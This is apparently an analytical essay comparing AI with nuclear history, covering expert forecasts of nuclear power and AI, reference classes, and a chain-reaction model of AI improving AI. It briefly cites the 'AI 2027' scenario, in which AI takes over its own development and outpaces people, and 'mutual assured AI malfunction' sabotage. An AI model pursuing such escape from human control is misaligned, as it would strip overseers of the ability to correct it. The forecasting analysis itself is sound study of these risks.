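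The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more disciplined method in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover battle, and asked what the parties would decide. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With the structured method, experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched each outcome to one of the possible decisions. The forecasts an administrator then derived from their answers were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of two or more cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

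The results favour a disciplined use of analogies, though even the most accurate group was wrong two times in five. Experts who could recall several cases may also have known more to begin with, so the number of cases may not explain their accuracy. Forecasting AI from nuclear energy alone lacks both the several cases and the direct experience that group had, since it uses one case and hardly anybody alive has direct experience of the Manhattan Project. It is also harder than the experts' task, because they chose from a short list of possible decisions and no such list exists for the future of AI.

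### Which past technologies belong in the set?

Using more cases raises the question of which ones. Forecasters call the set of past cases behind a forecast its reference class, and people disagree about the right one for AI. The answer matters, because the usual candidates point to quite different futures:

| Past technology | What it suggests about AI | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
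| Electricity | Large productivity gains, but only after decades | Users have to reorganise their work to get most of the benefit |
| The internet | Fast spread with little central control | Access and copying stay cheap |
| Aviation | Accidents become rarer even as use grows | Investigators can find the cause of a failure, and regulators can make companies fix it |
| Nuclear energy | Few producers, under close state control | Producers need scarce materials that governments can track |

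The last column is the most useful for settling such disputes. Electricity can be the better guide to productivity and aviation the better guide to accident investigation, so a forecaster does not have to decide what AI is most like overall. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) takes this approach, comparing AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with earlier waves of computing for how it spreads.

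Makrehchi also argues that societies have always brought great disruptions under control. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". But the Aztec and Inca states fell, and disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas. Because he counts this as a success, his reference class gives little reassurance about AI.

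People who accept the nuclear comparison still have to choose which part of nuclear history to compare with AI. In a paper on international security, OpenAI suggests that the closest parallel may be the early Cold War, when a range of new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. On that view, AI is more likely to cause a slow and uncertain chain of disruptions than one sudden catastrophe.

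The article criticises a one-sentence 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That criticism is a little unfair, because the statement compared how urgent the dangers were, not how they would unfold. The point about mechanism is still useful, because a forecaster who has a nuclear explosion in mind will look for a single dramatic event and could miss damage that builds up over years.

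### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or nuclear strategy for lessons about governing AI, and sorted them into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a powerful technology, when scientists and governments first try to control it. The second is international security and strategy. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the International Atomic Energy Agency is a favourite model. The fourth and newest is safety regulation within a country, including who should pay for a disaster and how companies should report accidents. Hatz finds the works in this last group quite optimistic.

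Hatz's main finding is that much of the research drawing lessons for AI from nuclear weapons does not depend on close similarity between the two. She identifies three uses of the comparison that remain valid despite large differences. Critics often object that AI is too different for such lessons to transfer, usually because it is a general-purpose technology.

Researchers have borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy to analyse AI. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea as "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall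 risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The nuclear record also contains warnings, such as Ord's about secrecy, and it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. After 1945, serious officials proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, which makes it easier to propose something equally bold for AI.

None of these uses is a forecast by itself. A concept describes how something could work without showing that it will. Sabotage, for example, deters only if each side can carry it out and the other side knows this. A bold proposal from the 1940s shows that politicians once considered an idea, but the original failed, and its history does not make the idea more likely to succeed now. Warnings come closest to forecasts, but "secrecy failed once" becomes a forecast about AI only when someone shows that the reasons for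 the failure are present in AI.

Hatz's selection of works probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. She left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that made no recommendation for AI. Most of the remaining researchers had already decided that the nuclear record was worth learning from. Her review is good evidence of how they use that record, but it does not test whether their lessons are correct. She also observes that early works focused on the 1940s and recent ones on later treaties and regulation, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

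### Is the comparison worth keeping?

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has won out over more than fifty others. She finds it useful for what it shows about concentrated power. Most Americans are uncomfortable with letting the president alone decide on a nuclear launch, members of Congress have tried to limit that authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. She sees similar worries about the heads of AI companies. This is a reasonable warning, in Hatz's sense, because one person's bad judgment is dangerous in either job.

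Gibbons also quotes a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that nothing in the world of nuclear weapons resembles the public release of a powerful, general capability that users can then improve. This is correct, and it rules out some forecasts. States never gave nuclear weapons to the public, so we cannot use the record of nuclear non-use to forecast how often members of the public will misuse AI. The forecast about leaks is unaffected because it concerns what happens before release.

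Even sceptics of the nuclear analogy draw lessons from nuclear history. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This argument also relies on analogy, so it needs the same check as the ones they doubt.

In *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons and complains that people reflexively liken it to electrification or the Industrial Revolution instead. Six months later, Gibbons described nearly the opposite habit. Both may be right about different audiences, since economists like to talk about electricity and security officials like to talk about nuclear weapons.

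Some of Chakravorti's reasons for preferring the nuclear comparison are stronger than others. Systemic risk and the need for coordination are good reasons, because electrification never threatened a global catastrophe and offers little guidance on avoiding one. The brinkmanship of the early nuclear years is a weaker parallel. It arose between two hostile states that could each devastate the other at short notice, and AI has not yet given any state that power. Chakravorti also cites weak institutions and market speculation, but speculation is no reason to prefer the nuclear comparison, since investors also speculated wildly in British railways in the 1840s and in American electricity companies in the 1920s.

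## How well did experts foresee each technology?

Most early forecasts about nuclear energy, and a growing number about AI, can now be checked against what happened. Physicists and energy planners greatly overestimated progress in some cases and greatly underestimated it in others, and AI forecasters have done the same.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that nobody should hope to get power from splitting atoms. According to *Splitting the Atom* (1933), an agency report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, he said experiments had proved such hopes to be "moonshine". Writers have quoted the word ever since as a warning about confident experts. Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper account of the speech, thought of the neutron chain reaction soon afterwards, and Enrico Fermi started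 his reactor nine years later.

People disagree about what Rutherford was ruling out. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out that he was discussing a new machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built at his Cambridge laboratory to fire protons at light elements such as lithium. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released roughly 70 times the energy the machine had given it, but only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. The machine therefore gave the protons about 14 million times as much energy as the reactions released.

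The popular press had made the opposite mistake about the same experiments. *Reynolds's*, a British newspaper quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, said that splitting the atom might multiply the electrical power available to mankind 160 times. That number probably came from the energy of a single successful hit and didn't account for the misses.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford took atomic energy more seriously than his public remarks suggest. Rutherford had privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he also feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace, which suggests he did not think its release impossible.

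Rutherford was right about accelerators, which still don't produce power. If the newspapers quoted him fairly, he was wrong to generalize beyond his evidence. He died in 1937, the year before Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission.

### From 44 tons to a pound or two

After the discovery of fission, the practical question was how much uranium a bomb would need. This depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflects escaping neutrons. No aeroplane of the time could have carried a bomb that heavy. Ord describes Perrin's estimate as being for uranium-235, but Perrin calculated it for ordinary uranium oxide.

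In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls estimated that an explosive chain reaction with fast neutrons would need "a pound or two" of nearly pure uranium-235. In the summary of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, written for the British government, they predicted an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite that would destroy the centre of a big city.

Frisch and Peierls also underestimated the critical mass by a factor of more than 20. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and its design needed a little under half of that to sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than they do. Neutrons form throughout a ball of uranium but escape only through its surface, so a larger ball loses a smaller share of them. If neutrons split uranium a third as readily as assumed, the ball has to be about three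 times as wide to sustain a chain reaction, and it then contains about 27 times as much uranium.

The mistake helped the project, because a bomb that needed a pound or two of uranium seemed worth investigating in wartime. The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee.

### Right about the explosion, wrong about the factory

The MAUD Committee (1941) proposed a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. Ord gives the committee's estimate of the total energy released as 3,600 tons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13,000 tons, but it used five or six times as much uranium. Per kilogram, the committee's 1,800 tons is about 160 tons, and the actual bomb produced about 200. That was a very good estimate for a weapon nobody had built, made four years before its first use.

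The committee did much worse at predicting the cost of the factory. It estimated that a plant able to enrich a kilogram of uranium a day would cost £5 million, or $20 million. The American enrichment plants cost more than 40 times as much, though at the end of the war they were producing about the same amount, enough for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. Some of the extra money paid for trying several methods at once, but the gaseous diffusion plant alone, the kind the committee had recommended, cost more than 20 times the estimate.

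The committee underestimated running costs by even more. Ord calculates that each uranium bomb cost about 70 times as much in operating expenses as the committee had expected, because a bomb took five or six times as much uranium as planned and each kilogram cost around 13 times as much to produce. The committee also expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early.

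The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had erred in the other direction. In 1939 he said that a bomb could never be made "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". He later joked that the Manhattan Project had proved him right, but at its peak the project employed about 0.2% of the US workforce and occupied 0.02% of the country's land.

The physics was easier to estimate because the critical mass and the force of the explosion depend on a few quantities, such as how readily a neutron splits a nucleus and how many neutrons each split releases. Physicists could measure these with tiny samples, and because the values are the same in a laboratory and in a bomb, each better measurement improved the estimate.

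The cost of a plant depends on thousands of parts, and in 1941 nobody had built most of them. The committee recommended pumping a uranium gas through very fine gauze, which uranium-235 passes through slightly faster, and assumed that existing gauze would do. It thought the job was not "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". But the gas corrodes most metals, and American engineers spent years developing a barrier that would last. Overlooking a problem like this almost always makes an estimate too low. Estimates rose as engineers learned more, and by late 1942 American planners expected a diffusion plant with the same output to cost $150 million, about a third of what they eventually spent building it.

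The committee warned that nobody could test the principle of the bomb on a small scale, and this looked like the riskiest part of the scheme. The principle proved sound, but the engineering, which had looked routine, ran far over budget.

### Too cheap to meter

Forecasts for civilian nuclear power were mostly too optimistic, though the most famous was more a personal prediction than an official one. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted that great regional famines would end and that people would live much longer.

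Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued since at least 1980 that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. The Atomic Energy Commission had a secret fusion programme, which Strauss championed but could not mention in public. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no support for this claim in Strauss's papers, as he reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The staff suggestions for the speech and the rest of the speech itself were about fission. A few days later, when reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors, Strauss repeated the prediction and said it might soon come true. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he stressed that fusion was a "very" long-range prospect.

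Wellock's evidence is convincing, but the phrase should not be treated as the experts' view. Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, because a government body "ought not to indulge in predictions". Electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of one in Cleveland called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel were a fifth of the bill, a customer whose fuel was free would still pay the other 80%, for the power station, the wires and the staff.

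### Ten times too much capacity

The official forecasts of the 1970s are a better test, because specialists made them for governments that were planning fuel supplies. Goodman and Krymm's 1975 article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, gave a most likely figure of 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000 and a maximum of 5,300. The IAEA later reported that the world had 438 plants with a capacity of 351 gigawatts at the end of 2000.

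Writers on nuclear power often give the agency's forecast as 4,450 gigawatts. That number does not appear in Goodman and Krymm's article, but it is exactly halfway between their two figures, so somebody probably averaged them. The average is a poor summary because they described the higher figure as a hypothetical case in which all obstacles specific to nuclear power disappeared. Their most likely figure is fairer to use, and it was still more than ten times too high.

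The error grew with the length of the forecast. The actual figures up to 1990 come from the Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009).

| Year | Most likely figure in 1975 (gigawatts) | Actual (gigawatts) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 135 | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 | 250 | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 1,350 | 328 | 4.1 |
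| 2000 | 3,600 | 351 | 10.3 |

Nuclear capacity had to grow by about 16% a year for 25 years to reach 3,600 gigawatts. That rate seemed cautious in 1975, because capacity had more than quadrupled in the previous five years and the price of oil had just quadrupled. Capacity actually grew by between 6% and 7% a year. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear stations to supply more than half of the world's electricity by the turn of the century, but the stations supplied about 16%.

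The two men knew how unreliable such forecasts were. Their article lists official forecasts of American nuclear capacity for 1980, which rose from 40 gigawatts in the 1962 forecast to 151 in the 1971 one, then fell to 102 in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, closest to the 1962 forecast. The 1971 forecast was less accurate despite nine more years of information, because most of that information came from a boom.

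Even the low ends of forecast ranges were far too high. The Atomic Energy Commission's lowest figure for world nuclear capacity in 2000, published in December 1974, was 2,450 gigawatts, seven times the actual capacity. An IAEA Bulletin estimate from about 1980 was lower, at 1,030 to 1,650 gigawatts, but its low end was still nearly three times the actual figure. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) charted a series of projections, each lower than the last, and said that projecting nuclear growth had become "a most difficult task".

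Forecasters eventually overcorrected. According to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, the International Energy Agency projected in 2000 that the world would have 323 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2020. It had about 390. The error was small compared with those of the 1970s, but planners had again assumed that the current trend would continue, which was a boom in 1975 and a slump in 2000.

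### AI forecasts that came too early

Early AI researchers were at least as optimistic as Strauss. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop thought a carefully chosen group could make significant progress on machine intelligence in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. An IBM machine finally beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

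These researchers had seen programs prove theorems and play board games, which people find hard, and they expected programs to master tasks that people find easy soon after. But recognising a face or understanding a sentence turned out to be much harder for a computer than formal logic.

Driverless cars are a more recent example. Google co-founder Sergey Brin suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded slowly to other American cities. A car can perform impressively in a demonstration if it handles 99% of situations,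 but a driverless taxi has to handle the remaining 1% as well.

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. An August 2026 article relayed by AI Forecast Ledger found that AI had changed radiologists' work but had not replaced them. Hinton was forecasting how well AI would read scans, but a radiologist's job includes much more than that.

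AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by mid-August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The failures included Hinton's forecast and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the public predictions that drew the most attention, which cautious ones rarely do, so this sample will make AI forecasters look less cautious than they are.

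### AI forecasts that came too late

Researchers get very different results when they ask a large group the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions settled so far.

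Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. Both groups also forecast AI's scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores AI reached, and specialists assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

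The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models raised all four scores. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about the main trend rather than four separate mistakes, but the superforecasters were further off than the specialists. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all four results, compared with about 1 in 500 for the specialists' forecasts.

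The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Specialists predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 320,000 tonnes, but the real figure was about 10,000. So the results do not support a general rule that experts underrate new technology.

AI researchers have also changed their minds. The research group AI Impacts has asked them several times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance of this happening by about 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, they gave the same chance of it happening by 2047. A 13-year change in one year suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

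*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how respondents' views changed over nine months. In mid-2025, 38% of the experts thought AI would most probably prove a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, by 2040. By spring 2026, 53% thought so. Most people's answers had barely changed, so a minority accounted for the rise.

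The panel also predicted how long a software task, measured in hours of human work, AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* (Bazir) reports that the panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis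 about prime numbers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

This result alone would not show that the panel was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. It is stronger evidence when combined with the olympiad and the test scores, where the surprises were all in the same direction.

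### The latest scorecards

People who follow AI closely have done better, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on a very hard mathematics test (40%, against an actual 40.7%), a little too high on a programming test, and much too low on cybersecurity (62%, against an actual 82%).

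They had more trouble forecasting AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. As with the bomb, technical performance was easier to forecast than what happened outside the laboratory, though this time revenue exceeded expectations.

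The best-known forecast that ran too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, so a year in the scenario takes about 16 months in reality. FutureSearch, a company that had expected slower progress, initially found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later its forecasters wrote that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close".

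*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how well several groups predicted the pace of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. These findings fit the record of failed public predictions better than they appear to, because AI Forecast Ledger counts a forecast as a failure even if it comes true a year late.

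Reviews of past AI forecasts show mixed results. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, most of them for the year ahead, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked ten predictions about what AI would not manage that year. By mid-August, AI had proved one wrong by finishing a Pokémon video game in about 50 hours of play.

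These recent results cover only a few years, during which AI improved quickly. American forecasts of nuclear capacity in 1980 also seemed too low for a time, and forecasters raised them, but then the boom ended. Forecasters who now raise their AI predictions because earlier ones were too low could overshoot, as nuclear forecasters did in 1971.

### Does a confident denial mean that a breakthrough is near?

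People discussing AI often cite Rutherford's remark because of its timing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that Szilard had his idea less than a day after the newspaper report of the speech. People often conclude from this that when experts call something impossible, it may be about to happen.

We remember experts' denials mainly when events refute them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts rule out 100 inventions for the next ten years and call another 100 likely, and that five of the first group and 40 of the second arrive in that time. A historian could then tell five striking stories about experts who were wrong just before a breakthrough. But the other 95 denials would have been correct, and a denial would still have been a good reason to lower one's estimate of an invention's chances from 40% to 5%.

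Nobody has a complete list of expert denials, so nobody knows how often they proved right. But it is easy to find experts who doubted a technology that then never arrived. Sceptics said that a nuclear-powered aircraft would be impractical, and the United States spent about $1 billion on one before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. In 1989 most physicists rejected two chemists' claim to have produced fusion in a jar at room temperature, and no one has been able to make it work.

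Fusion power is the most useful case because it has a long record. Strauss's warning of 1955 has held for more than 70 years, and no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. The optimists did much worse. Also in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 British scientists announced that they had probably achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, but they withdrew the claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

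Fusion may still succeed, and if it does, people will quote the sceptics as they now quote Rutherford. The popular lesson that denials come before breakthroughs therefore needs a time limit, because without one any denial can count if we wait long enough. Rutherford's statement falls just within a ten-year limit, but Strauss's does not.

We can better judge a denial by looking at the evidence behind it. Rutherford had good evidence about one method, but nuclear power came from another that nobody had yet found. Bohr knew that method but underestimated how much industry a country would commit to it. Physicists rejected cold fusion after trying and failing to reproduce the result, which is much stronger evidence than Rutherford or Bohr had.

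The 2022 tournament comes closest to a fair sample, because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. Predicting that nothing would change was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster, though it would have missed the olympiad gold. It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

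## Does a nuclear chain reaction resemble AI that improves AI?

Forecasts of AI progress could be badly wrong if AI began to speed up its own development. Frontier developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, and a better model should do this work better. Many writers have compared this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, and the comparison predates the term "artificial intelligence".

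### From Turing's pile to Fermi's

In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile. A neutron that enters a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, because an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few minds respond with a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument and was meant only to encourage belief.

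Turing was describing how a single mind responds to ideas. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, applied a similar thought to machines that build machines. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or some step in the loop may fail to keep up with the others.

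In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky connected Good's idea to a real reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Fermi had calculated that *k*, the number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57, so it would have been dangerous to assume that 57 layers would behave much like 56. With layer 57 in place, the team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. At that point *k* was 1.0006.

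Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, whereas one fission is much like another. He thought one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average. In a later paper, he started from Good's argument and asked how fast a machine's intelligence would grow if the machine kept using it to improve itself.

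One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay thought the Fermi story supported his opponent, the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had used an economic model to conclude that a sudden takeoff was unlikely, and Fermi had also trusted a model, which proved right. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no numerical model either. The second reader was right about both. Fermi could predict the threshold because his team had measured smaller piles, and in 2008 nobody had comparable measurements for AI.

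*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same events to argue for caution. Fermi's team built the pile under the stands of a university sports ground in a major city, with few of the precautions we would now expect. They avoided disaster because Fermi understood the process in advance. AI developers understand their models far less well. This is a better use of the story than the 2008 one because it doesn't require AI to have the same kind of threshold as a pile.

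### Why operators can control a reactor

If a chain reaction starts with *N*₀ fissions, the number after *g* generations is *N* = *N*₀ × *k*ᵍ. After 1,000 generations, the number is about 21,000 times *N*₀ if *k* = 1.01 and about 0.00004 times *N*₀ if *k* = 0.99. A 2% difference in *k* therefore changes the number of fissions by a factor of about 500 million.

A generation lasts about a thousandth of a second in a graphite pile like Fermi's and about a hundred-millionth of a second in a bomb, so a thousand generations pass in about a second or less. If every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission, Fermi's pile would have doubled its output about once a second at *k* = 1.0006. In half a minute its output would have grown by a factor of tens of millions, too fast for anyone to manage by adjusting a control rod by hand.

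Operators can control a reactor because a few of the neutrons are released late. When uranium-235 splits, some of the fragments are unstable and release a neutron after a delay, about 13 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons make up only about 0.65% of the total, but they lengthen the average generation in Fermi's pile to roughly 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, which is 85 times as long as without them. At *k* = 1.0006, output then doubles about every 100 seconds, close to the two minutes that Fermi's team observed.

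This protection works only while the chain reaction depends on the late neutrons. Once *k* exceeds about 1.0065, the neutrons that appear immediately can sustain the reaction by themselves. Physicists call this point prompt criticality. Beyond it, output can double many times in a second, so operators of power reactors stay well below it.

A reactor that exceeds this margin of 0.65% does not always explode, although *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. The outcome depends on whether something in the process pushes *k* back down. In some research reactors, *k* falls so quickly as the fuel heats up that operators go past prompt criticality on purpose, and the burst of power ends by itself. A reactor without such a safeguard can explode, as one at Chernobyl did in 1986.

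### AI below its threshold

The usual model of AI that improves AI comes from the economics of innovation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, for example how efficiently it uses a fixed amount of compute. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means more research, and choose the units so that *A* starts at 1. The rate of improvement is then

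d*A*/d*t* = *A*¹⁺ᶜ

The number *c* is the balance of two effects. Better software adds research capacity, which speeds up progress, but good ideas become harder to find, which slows it down. If the first effect is larger, *c* is positive.

If *c* = 0.5, dividing both sides by *A*¹·⁵ and integrating gives 2 − 2/√*A* = *t*, so *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)². As *t* approaches 2, *A* grows without limit. If *c* = 0, *A* = eᵗ, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *c* = −0.5, *A* = (1 + *t*/2)².

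| Time | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0 | *c* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | | 22,026 | 36 |

The infinity is a sign that the model no longer fits the world. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. People in the field think the curve could fit for a while, until progress reaches some limit.

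The last column shows the biggest difference between AI and a pile: AI below its threshold keeps improving, though at a slowing rate, whereas a chain reaction below its threshold dies out. At *c* = −0.5, the software is 36 times as good at time 10 as at the start, although its growth rate has fallen to a sixth of its initial value. Software improvements remain in use, so even a small one adds to the total. A neutron disappears when a nucleus absorbs it, so each generation has to replace the one before. A real pile always has a few stray neutrons, so the radiation in Fermi's pile stopped rising and levelled off instead of falling to nothing.

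The thresholds also differ in that a chain reaction switches from shrinking to growing at *k* = 1, while AI progress switches from slowing down to speeding up at *c* = 0. A chain reaction with *k* fixed above 1 grows exponentially, but AI progress does so only when *c* is exactly 0. Someone who pictures AI as a nuclear pile could therefore expect too little progress below the threshold and, above it, miss that the growth rate would keep rising.

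### How large are the returns to research?

Economists usually describe the same balance by the returns to research, *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, defines *r* by what happens when the number of researchers doubles. If the efficiency of the software eventually doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2. Once AI does the research, an *r* above 1 could produce accelerating growth, while an *r* below 1 means that progress gradually slows, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* In the equation above, *c* is positive when *r* is greater than 1.

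*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. It then works out what these would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three areas, *λ*, the effect of extra researchers on the pace of progress, is 1.40, and *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1.01. The returns *r* are *λ*/*β*, or about 1.4, and *c* is *λ* − *β*, or 0.39.

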